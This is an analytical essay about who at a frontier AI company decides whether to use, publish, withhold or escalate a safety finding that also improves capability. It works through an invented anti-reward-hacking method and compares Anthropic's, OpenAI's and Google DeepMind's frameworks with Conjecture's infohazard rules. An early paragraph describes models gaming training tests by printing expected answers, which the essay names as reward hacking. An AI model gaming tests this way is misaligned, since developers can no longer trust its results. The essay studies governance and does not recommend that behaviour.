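# Who decides what an AI company does with a safety finding that also makes its models more capable

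## What a safety finding with capability value is, and what has to be decided about it

AI companies employ researchers to make their systems safer, and some of what these researchers find also makes the systems better at their tasks or cheaper to train. Such a result is a capability-laden safety finding. Unlike most safety results, it requires the company to decide whether to train its products with the new method, leave the method unused, publish it, or pass the question to someone with more authority or more independence.

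### Two kinds of research that overlap

A frontier AI company trains the largest and most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

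Capability research aims to make models better at tasks of any kind, or to reach the same performance with less computing power (compute). Safety research aims to make models behave as intended and to find out whether they do. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic divided safety research into "alignment capabilities", which develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science", which tests whether those methods work and looks for their flaws. Anthropic classed research on making language models more efficient separately, as "capabilities", and said it generally does not publish such work because it does not want to speed up the field.

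Safety and capability research overlap because both study how training shapes a model's behaviour. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers so that its outputs score better on some measure. Capability researchers want the score to rise faster, while safety researchers worry about whether it measures the right thing. For example, a model learning to write software may find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, such as printing the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a safety problem because the model has learned to cheat, and it wastes compute because the training steps that rewarded cheating taught the model no programming. A good fix therefore makes the model both safer and more capable.

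*When is AI safety research harmful* describes two ways safety research can make AI systems more capable. The research can make it easier for people to get AI systems to do what they want, which is most of what makes a system useful. It can also require new abilities. For example, a system that learns human preferences from examples may need a very good model of human psychology. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* adds that safer models are often more useful, so a company may not want rivals to have its best safety work, such as a reliable way to reduce reward hacking.

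Researchers disagree about how much safety and capability research overlap. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* contrasts the view that the two advance together with a "capability-independent safety hypothesis", on which safety work can proceed through theory and older models. If that hypothesis were right, safety findings that also improve capability would be fairly rare. The long argument over reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model towards the answers they prefer, suggests that such findings are not rare. Anthropic insists that the method was safety research while granting that it also generates economic value.

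*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that no canonical line separates safety research from capability research. It treats capability gains from safety work as "leakage" and proposes a fund that pays only for projects whose measured correlation with general capability stays under a threshold. That threshold could help a funder choose between projects, but it does little to help a company decide what to do with a result its safety team already has.

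### An invented example

In this invented case, a safety team at a frontier company assigns a group of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to find ways to stop other models from gaming their training tests. The agents try many variations in training on small experimental models, and one variation stops the gaming. Models trained this way also reach the same capability as before with 20% less training compute.

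Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the usual way of measuring such a gain in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). A compute multiplier is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method needs an amount C to reach some level of capability, the new method needs 0.8C, and the multiplier is

C / 0.8C = 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

With the new method, a company with a $1 billion training budget could spend $800 million to train the model it had planned and keep $200 million. Or it could spend the full $1 billion and get a model that would have cost $1.25 billion under the old method. This assumes, for simplicity, that the whole budget buys compute at a fixed price.

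Amodei expects companies to put any gain in efficiency straight back into training smarter models, because he thinks smarter models are so valuable. So deciding to use the method would probably mean, in practice, deciding to build a more capable model. But the company could instead adopt the fix for test-gaming, train with 20% less compute and keep capability the same.

A multiplier of 1.25 is unremarkable by industry standards. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2, and once in a while of about 10. He guessed that all such improvements together came to roughly a factor of 4 per year at the start of 2025. At that pace, the invented finding is worth about two months of progress (ln 1.25 / ln 4 ≈ 0.16 years). But ten findings of this size, if their gains stacked fully, would multiply to 1.25^10, or about 9.3. A company's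 standing practice for such findings therefore matters much more than what it does with any one of them.

### The four decisions

The first decision is whether to use the method in product training, meaning the training of models that the company will sell or use at scale. Somebody has already trained an experimental model with the method, since nobody could have learned that it saves 20% otherwise. Anthropic points out that most evidence in safety research comes from training and testing models. Leaving the finding unused, the second option, therefore means keeping it out of product training.

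Publication is a separate question from use, and the two combine freely:

| | Kept secret | Published |
|---|---|---|
| **Used in product training** | The company gets the safety fix and the saving; rivals get neither | Everyone can have both |
| **Left unused** | Nobody gains until someone else finds the method | Rivals can train with it while the company does not |

"Withholding" can refer to three of these four cells, so the word misleads unless the speaker says what is being withheld and from whom. The top left cell is awkward because, from outside, caution about an infohazard (true information whose spread could cause harm) looks the same as protecting a commercial lead. *On closed-door AI safety research* grants that a company may be right not to publish a safety result that would speed up everyone's capabilities, but notes that the same company may still want the capability boost for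 itself.

The bottom right cell is coherent, although it sounds odd. A company might think the whole field needs the fix for test-gaming and still decline to speed up its own models. The drawback is that its rivals would also get the 1.25 multiplier, and they might be willing to use it.

The decisions also differ in how easily the company can reverse them. It can start using a method later if it holds off now, but it can't take back a method it has published. Publication may depend on how the method is classified, in which case whoever classifies it largely decides whether it is published. The invented method is a training algorithm that makes models more honest, which puts it among Anthropic's "alignment capabilities", but it also makes training more efficient, which puts it among the "capabilities" work that Anthropic generally keeps to itself.

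The fourth decision is whether to escalate, which means passing the other three decisions to someone else. It comes first, and it initially falls to whoever notices that the finding has capability value, because an executive or director cannot rule on a method that nobody has mentioned to them.

### Who might decide, and what deciding means

Four groups could plausibly decide what the company does with such a finding. The safety researchers who ran the project understand the method best and know about it first. Executives already control the training budget and the product schedule, and they answer for both. The board of directors, or a trust that appoints directors, stands above the executives and can look beyond the next product release. Outside bodies, such as a government agency or an independent auditor, depend less on the company's success than people inside it do.

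A decision right is the recognised authority to settle a question, and people involved in a decision often have less authority than that. An adviser gives an opinion that the decider may ignore. The holder of a veto can block a choice but cannot choose a replacement. For example, a board committee with a veto over product training could use it to keep the invented method out of the next model, but not to order the company to publish. Other parties have only a right to information. A California act, for instance, requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, but it gives the office no power to approve or forbid that use.

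A company can divide these roles among several parties. The safety team might advise, the head of research decide, a board committee hold a veto, and a regulator learn of the decision afterwards. The roles can also differ by decision. For example, researchers might be free to publish a finding but have no say over its use in product training. The companies' published safety frameworks assign some of these roles, mostly for decisions about models.

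### The legal default: the company owns the finding

The discoverers usually have no claim of their own to what they find. Under American patent law, an invention first belongs to the inventor, who then has to sign it over. In *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that employment alone does not give an employer title to an employee's invention. The wording of the agreement can also matter a great deal. Mark Holodniy, a research fellow at Stanford, had promised the university that he would "agree to assign" his inventions. He later signed a form at the company Cetus under which he "do[es] hereby assign" them. An appeals court read the first as a promise and the second as a transfer, so Roche, which had bought the relevant part of Cetus, held a share in the patents on an HIV test. The Supreme Court did not review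 that reading.

Under a 1933 holding, someone hired to make an invention who succeeds must assign the patent to the employer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *U.S. Supreme Court Holds the Bayh-Dole Act Only Lets Employers Keep What They Already Have* (2011) that the Court's majority passed over this holding. A safety team instructed to stop models gaming their tests comes close to fitting the 1933 description.

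AI companies use contracts to settle the point rather than leaving it to case law. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, the first claim in its *Complaint* (2025) was breach of an "Employee Confidential Information and Invention Assignment Agreement". The outlet PPC Land reported in *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* that the agreement covers inventions, ideas and processes as well as trade secrets. xAI's accusations against Li are only allegations, but the contract shows how much an AI company can ask its staff to sign away.

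California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, limits such contracts. Under section 2870 of its Labor Code, reproduced in Justia's *2020 California Code* (2020), an employer cannot claim an invention that an employee developed entirely on their own time and without the employer's equipment or secrets. This limit does not apply if the invention relates to the employer's business or results from work for the employer, so it would not help the safety team in the example. Under section 2860, in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* (2025), everything an employee acquires because of the job, apart from pay, belongs to the employer.

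Trade-secret law then governs who may disclose the finding. The federal definition in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers methods, techniques and processes, provided that the owner takes reasonable measures to keep them secret and that they have economic value because others do not know them. A method that saves $200 million on a single training budget easily meets the requirement of economic value. Under the same section, a person who discloses a secret without consent, knowing that they had a duty to keep it, commits misappropriation. Information that an employee has merely memorised can still be a trade secret, according to *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. So a researcher who published the invented method against the company's wishes would risk a lawsuit. AI companies favour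 such suits partly because other legal protection for AI technology is limited, lawyers told Law360 for *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

However, keeping a method secret does not stop a rival from finding it independently and using it freely. The United States Code excludes independent derivation from the "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret.

It makes little difference that AI agents found the method. The US Patent and Trademark Office confirmed in *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) that only natural persons can be inventors and that AI systems are tools. This could complicate a patent if no human conceived the method, but the definition of a trade secret does not mention an inventor.

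Employees have one narrow, protected way around the company's secrecy. A California act bars frontier developers from punishing staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The same staff may also report violations of the act. Disclosing a cheaper training method would rarely be protected on either ground.

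All this makes the decision the company's to take. Which people take it on the company's behalf is a matter for its internal rules.

### A question with little literature of its own

Very few people have written about who inside a company should decide what to do with a safety finding that also makes its models more capable. Most of the useful evidence concerns related decisions about models and publication.

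*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and recommends that technical alignment papers routinely include a short assessment of that risk. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) similarly warns that alignment methods could be deliberately abused, but opposes halting the research. Both papers discuss what other people might do with a method, but neither addresses who at the company should decide what to do with it. *On closed-door AI safety research* is closer to that question because it examines why companies keep safety work to themselves, but it relies partly on anecdotes from current and former staff and describes itself as speculative in places.

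*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined how companies govern the AI systems that they use only internally. It concluded that such governance appeared to be absent, and proposed that each company create a board and a team to supervise the use of these systems. The proposal was made for models and only partly applies to training methods. A company knows when it has a new model because it has paid for a training run and named the result, but it may not notice a new method, which can be a few lines of code that an employee copies into the next run.

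## What the written rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say

Each of the three companies has published a safety framework, which is a policy on the most severe risks from its models. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google has the Frontier Safety Framework, which applies to the models that Google DeepMind builds. These are the nearest thing to public rules on who decides how a company handles a dangerous gain in capability, but they were written with models in mind. The invented example is about a method for making models, which stops them gaming their tests and has a compute multiplier of 1.25. Finding out who would decide what to do with that method means applying each framework to it in turn.

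### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate documents. The policy works mainly through Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether their benefits justify the risks.

Most reviews therefore happen on a schedule. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis in two situations, neither of which is triggered by a research finding. The first is when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either from automated research or from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend). Anthropic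 then has 30 days to publish.

Each report describes the state of affairs on its coverage date. If the safety team finished its experiments just after that date, Anthropic could immediately put the method into its next large training run. The next report might come half a year later, and it would discuss the resulting model only if Anthropic had deployed it by then.

The agents that found the method are more likely to be reviewed than the method itself. A Risk Report must cover any internal models that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The agents in the example work with little supervision, so they might count, though Anthropic doesn't say how to measure either "large-scale" or "fully autonomous". If they do count, the report has to assess what harm they could cause and how well the company's precautions work, but it does not have to list what they discovered.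 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on the review that comes before internal deployment, which is again a review of a model.

The method could still enter a Risk Report as a safeguard. Anthropic has to describe its alignment measures for each model a report covers, and a training method that stops cheating is one. The company must then either keep its practice in line with the description or record the change, which gives the safeguard some protection against being quietly dropped. The 20% saving has no separate entry and would be reflected, if at all, only in the capability scores of models trained with the method.

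Under the policy, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and decide on "any downstream deployment or development plans". The policy has no rule for when they disagree. After approving a report, they promptly send it, with their decisions and the internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic that elects members of the board.

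"Development plans" is a broad phrase, and the RSO's duties are also broad. They include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions" on the basis of risk assessments, and making judgement calls about what the policy means. An RSO who heard about the invented method could therefore declare its use in product training a relevant development decision and insist that it needs their approval. No other provision in the three frameworks comes as close to giving someone the right to decide what happens with a single finding. But the RSO first has to hear about the method, and the policy doesn't require anyone to report one.

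The chief executive and the RSO cannot approve a Risk Report alone if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The board and the LTBT must then both explicitly approve it. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a company's systems add relatively little to the danger that other developers' systems pose anyway. Anthropic allowed such arguments when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now reasons that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

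People will naturally make this argument about compute multipliers. Multipliers of about 1.25 are routine, so an executive could answer any worry about this one by saying that rivals will soon have something similar. The board and the trustees would have to approve that answer if a Risk Report depended on it, but they might never hear of it if it settled the matter in a meeting about which training methods to use next.

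### What Anthropic publishes and what staff can report

The policy has no rule on whether to publish a research result, but it does have rules on what Anthropic may remove from the public version of a Risk Report. The permitted reasons include public safety, as well as protecting trade secrets and the details of training methods. The invented method could qualify on both grounds. Anthropic has to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, but warns that the justification will often be very general.

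More people see the full text inside the company, where at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and all staff with regular clearance receive one with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all of those staff were entitled to the unredacted version. Anthropic restricted access because some information may be both important to the risk assessment and highly sensitive. A safety method that saves a fifth of the training budget would fit that description.

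METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into these limits in the autumn of 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders who wanted to check them could not see most of the evidence that had persuaded METR. The redacted material was the same kind of information as a safety finding that also makes models more capable.

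Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions would stop a reader from judging its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The LTBT can also ask for a review at any time, and it approves the choice of reviewer. Reviewers receive a nearly complete text and may publish their disagreements, including those about the redactions, but they may not reveal confidential details and cannot block anything. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the new reports as valuable for transparency but still largely reliant on self-reporting.

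A researcher who objects to what Anthropic does with a finding can try its channel for reporting noncompliance. Staff may report anonymously to the RSO, to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, or, if the complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to protect the person from retaliation. It updates the board quarterly on all reports, and promptly on any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

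However, the channel is for breaches of the policy, and adopting a cheaper training method doesn't breach it. A complaint would have a better chance if, for example, executives had left the resulting model out of a Risk Report that should have covered it. Anthropic (2026) added a way for employees to make informal inquiries about possible violations in an update it released internally in February and published in March. This may be more useful for a researcher who is unsure whether a finding falls under the policy, though it gives the researcher no say in the outcome.

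### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is in its second version, dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI committed to reviewing it at least once a year, so details may have changed since. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, it sets a "High" threshold and a more serious "Critical" one.

The framework requires a review of any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, and agents that represent a substantial increase in capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. So, as at Anthropic, the agents that found the method might come under review. The method is closest to OpenAI's last example, "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly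 significant increases in capability". (A distilled model is a smaller one that learns from a larger one's outputs.) But that example still concerns a model, and a gain is hardly unexpected if the safety team has already measured it.

Suppose OpenAI trains a frontier model with the method. Before release, staff run automated tests for the tracked capabilities and send the results, in a Capabilities Report, to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper investigation. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report explains how the company will keep the risk down. The SAG then recommends deployment, further testing or stronger safeguards. The anti-cheating method could appear in the Safeguards Report as evidence that the model follows instructions as intended.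 The SAG would then see the safety benefit without being asked to consider the saving.

The SAG only advises. OpenAI gives all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk, to its "Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can decide without the SAG's participation, and OpenAI states that the SAG cannot "filibuster".

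The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the leadership. According to the framework's appendix on decision-making, the SSC can review decisions and require reports from the leadership, while "the Board" may reverse a decision or mandate a different course. Read literally, this means the SSC has to go to the full board to change a decision. Anthropic's policy contains no equivalent statement. It calls for the board and the LTBT to be informed of most decisions, and for their approval only in the marginal-risk case.

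The board's power to reverse decisions makes little difference to the hypothetical finding unless somebody makes a decision that it can reverse. When a research manager adds a method to the next training run, the SAG receives no report and makes no recommendation, so the SSC has nothing to review. The SAG can settle unclear cases, but only on whether the framework covers a particular model. It may also recommend longer-term changes that upcoming models will need to keep risks acceptable. If the SAG were worried about safety findings that also make models more capable, it could use that power to propose a standing rule for them, which the leadership could accept or reject.

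OpenAI gives comparisons with rivals a narrower role than Anthropic does, and its board has no special part in them. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and assess that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. An executive could not invoke this rule by arguing that rivals would soon find the same compute multiplier, because no rival would have released such a system yet. But adopting the method does not loosen any safeguard on a model, so these conditions would not apply to it.

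Anyone at OpenAI can raise concerns about possible violations of the framework "or about its implementation". They can also request a summary of test results and of the SAG's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information.

### Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions, and lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but less than severe harm. Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before first deploying it externally. It reassesses later versions if they have materially improved and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

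To find out whether a version has improved that much, Google compares versions after each round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. It considers the model's provenance, size and benchmark scores, among other things. A method for stopping test-gaming would probably be used in post-training, so this check would catch any large effect of the method, but only after Google had used it.

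Google's rules do not cover the decision to use the method in the first place. Training the next model with a cheaper method is further development. If a model reaches none of the levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development as well as deployment. If it reaches a critical level for AI research, Google requires two kinds of precaution. Security measures, which guard against theft of the model, also apply to further development. Measures against misuse or misbehaviour apply to external deployment and "high-risk" internal deployment, but Google says it does not require them for further development.

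High-risk internal deployment includes using models to automate AI research. If the agents in the example came from a model that had reached one of the relevant levels, someone would have to approve their use before they started work. The company would again be reviewing the agents but not their research.

Google's framework does not name the committee or officer who decides. External deployments and high-risk internal ones go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework. A short section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalation, but the framework describes no channel for staff who think the company has broken its own rules. A Google DeepMind researcher might know where to take a finding, but an outsider cannot tell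 from this document whether a safety specialist, a product executive or a lawyer would make the final decision.

### Why models are the trigger, and what that misses

All three frameworks appear to require a review when there is a model or a plan to deploy one, but not when there is a research finding. There are good reasons for this design. A training method harms nobody until someone trains a model with it, so a company that tests every important model should see the consequences of every important method. Models are also easier to track than methods, and a committee that had to approve every efficiency gain would either slow research badly or approve nearly everything with little scrutiny.

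The design works less well for decisions made before a model exists. By the time a company tests the finished model, it has spent the training budget, and the people who would have to recommend holding the model back know what it cost. OpenAI and Google both allow for checks during development, but even those checks test models that are already partly trained.

The frameworks govern what a company discloses about its models' risks, but none of them assigns the decision to publish a method. If a company publishes its method, it may make a rival's models more capable, and the company's own testers will never see those models. Anthropic generally doesn't publish work on efficiency, but that practice is not part of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

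In a roadmap of October 19, 2026, Anthropic wrote that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address how quickly AI development proceeds, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A policy on pace could in principle cover the methods that determine it. For now, findings count under the existing rules only when there are enough of them.

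### How many findings it takes

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet Anthropic's is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that the company observes AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate or expects them to. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, compute grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain in what it calls effective scale. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

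A single finding with a multiplier of 1.25, on top of a normal year, lifts the gain from 9 to 9 × 1.25 = 11.25. The number of extra findings n needed to reach 81 follows from

9 × 1.25^n = 81, so n = ln 9 / ln 1.25 ≈ 9.8.

About ten such findings in a year would therefore double the rate of progress:

| Extra findings in the year | Yearly gain | Pace compared with a normal year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1.00 |
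| 1 | 11.25 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 27.5 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 83.8 | 2.02 |

The calculation assumes that the gains multiply in full. If two methods removed the same waste, their gains would overlap and the company would need more than ten findings. These findings must also be in addition to the usual ones. Efficiency normally improves 3-fold in a year, which equals about five multipliers of 1.25 (ln 3 / ln 1.25 ≈ 4.9), so with compute growing as usual, doubling the rate would take about fifteen in all.

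How the company uses the saving also matters. If it uses 20% less compute to train models that are only as capable as it had planned, compute grows 2.4-fold instead of 3-fold while efficiency grows 3.75-fold, so the product is still 9. Progress by this measure is unchanged, although the company could use the method to speed up at any time.

Ten findings would not be enough by themselves. Anthropic also requires that the automation of research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The invented method would count as automated research, since AI agents found it. If human researchers had found ten equally good methods without much help from AI, the same 81-fold gain would not meet the threshold. This makes sense for a rule meant to catch AI systems improving AI systems in a loop, but it makes the threshold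 a poor guide to how much capability a company's safety team is adding.

An earlier version of the policy counted efficiency gains more directly. From October 2024, Anthropic scheduled comprehensive assessments partly by whether "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, had increased 4-fold. Seven efficiency gains of 1.25 times each would have passed that threshold with no additional hardware (1.25^7 ≈ 4.8). The current version uses calendar time instead of effective compute.

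On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had determined it had met the doubling threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models, according to the filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Five days earlier, AP (2026) had reported an outside analysis that found Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year before.

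The margin was already thin in the summer. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the line, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. If Anthropic's illustrative 9-fold baseline applied, going from 1.97 to 2 would take a multiplier of only about 1.07 (9^0.03). One finding like the invented one would more than close that gap, but no provision in the policy would have required a decision on that finding in particular.

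Meeting the threshold changes Anthropic's duties, but it does not give anyone the right to decide what happens to a finding. The company plans ambitious security research, more systematic alignment assessments and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development work. It would use AI to search the logs for security threats, for worrying behaviour by people or models, and for training processes that conflict with the published principles for Claude, its family of models. The logs might well record when a team adopts a new method, but the search would presumably not flag an honest method for stopping cheating.

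Anthropic also promises to delay development in some circumstances, and a delay could include leaving a method out of product training. One such circumstance is when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It is unclear whether the November determination brings this promise closer to taking effect. "Highly capable" describes a model, whereas the determination concerns the pace of progress across models, and Anthropic assessed that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The RSO, who makes the judgement calls on interpretation, would have to decide.

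OpenAI's comparable threshold is higher and has a stricter consequence. AI self-improvement becomes Critical if a model is equivalent to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. If OpenAI's 2024 pace matched Anthropic's 9-fold year, a fivefold speed-up would need about forty extra findings a year (4 × 9.8 ≈ 39). Google gives no number. Its first critical level for AI research applies when a model's use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the main consequence is stronger security.

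So a safety team could produce a finding like the hypothetical one every few months for years without reaching any of these thresholds. The table below lists roles in decisions about models, and its last row gives each company's closest equivalent to a rule for a single finding.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts a review** | The calendar, or a model with significantly greater capability or risk | A deployment that might reach a capability threshold | A new frontier model's first external deployment, or a material improvement in a later version |
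| **Advises** | Internal experts and other staff; often outsiders | SAG | Internal and external experts, as needed |
| **Decides** | Chief executive and RSO; the board and LTBT must also approve if the case rests largely on marginal risk | Chief executive or a delegate | An unnamed "governance function" |
| **Can reverse the decision** | Not specified | The board | Not specified |
| **Is informed** | Board, LTBT and at least 200 employees; the public, with redactions | SSC; employees on request; the public, with redactions | Governments, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk |
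| **Rule for a single finding** | The RSO approves "relevant" development decisions | None; the SAG could propose one | None |

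## The case for letting safety researchers decide

When the safety team first measures the 20% saving, nobody else at the company knows about it. Until the team tells someone, it controls what happens to the method, regardless of the company's rules. Some people think the company should formally give the team that control.

One argument for letting safety researchers decide is that they ran the experiments, so they should know better than an executive reading a summary how solid the saving is and whether the fix for test-gaming works without it. They may also notice dangers before anyone else does. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a fast-widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Those fears concern models rather than safety findings, and they may be wrong, but outsiders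 could hardly have formed them about systems they had never used.

Timing also matters, because a secret is easiest to keep while few people know it. Conjecture, an AI company founded to work on alignment, illustrates this in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^30, or about 74%. At 95% each, it is 21%. By the same calculation, at 99% each, a team of five has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, while the 200 or more Anthropic employees who receive an unredacted Risk Report have at most a 13% chance. This calculation crudely assumes that each person's discretion is independent of everyone else's, but a team that needs permission to contain a finding still has to tell more people about it to get that permission.

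The remaining argument is that executives and safety researchers are paid to think about different things. Executives answer for revenue and the product schedule, while companies hire safety researchers to look for what could go wrong. An executive who hears about the invented method will probably think first of the $200 million, whereas a safety researcher is more likely to ask what the company would do with a more capable model.

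### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture's July 2022 policy appears to be the fullest published set of rules for such findings. The company expected its alignment research to find ways to make AI more capable, and wanted to keep those methods from people who would use them without restraint. Its list of presumed infohazards includes any new technique that trains networks faster. It also includes Conjecture's interest in a technique someone else has already published, since revealing that interest would draw attention to the technique.

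Every project has one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before it moves to a wider level |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret** | Individuals on a written list | Every project member and the infohazard coordinator |
| **Private** | Named groups, such as everyone at Conjecture | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| **Public** | Anyone | Already at the widest level; Conjecture treats this as irreversible |

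The infohazard coordinator has access to every secret and private project, and sets the secrecy level of each new one together with the project's leader. At Conjecture, the coordinator was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. Anyone can ask the coordinator to make a new project secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. The general rule is "need to know". People on a secret project may tell colleagues only that they are working on something secret, and they share details by word of mouth where possible. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior leader, loses their job.

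### The invented method under Conjecture's rules

Suppose the safety team has five members and its company has adopted this policy. A project to stop models gaming their tests could conceivably make training more efficient, so it should have been secret from the start. If it wasn't, a member can propose making it secret once the efficiency gain appears, and everyone who already knows about it goes on the list. The method is easy to classify because it is plainly a new technique that trains networks faster.

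Only the five researchers and the coordinator now know about the finding. Conjecture's policy has no rule on using a finding in products, but the engineers who train the products can't use this one because they aren't on the list of people who know about it.

If a researcher wants the fix in the next product, the team could make the project private, which would let the whole company know about it. All six members would have to agree, so each researcher has a veto. But the team could also add engineers to the secret list one by one. A member proposes a name, and if anyone objects, the coordinator decides. One willing researcher could therefore propose ten engineers, and the coordinator could approve them all over the objections of the other four. The researchers can block wide sharing and publication, but a chief executive who is also the coordinator needs the help of only one of them to get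 the method into product training.

Publication would need the consent of every project member and then of the outsiders. Conjecture was considering well-known alignment researchers for this role, including Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They would have to decide whether sharing a fix that every company needs is worth also sharing a saving that every company would use. Conjecture lets a team clear selected facts for wider sharing, such as that a fix exists, but the team could not easily release the fix without the saving because both come from the same change to the training code.

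The policy also predates research by AI agents. Agents can't avoid writing down their work, as Conjecture's staff try to do, so the invented method would be in experiment logs before any human had read about it. An access list for people would achieve little unless it also covered the logs and any other agents that could search them.

### Nondisclosure at MIRI and review at Anthropic

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had already decided to keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly chose to release them. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced the policy in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018).

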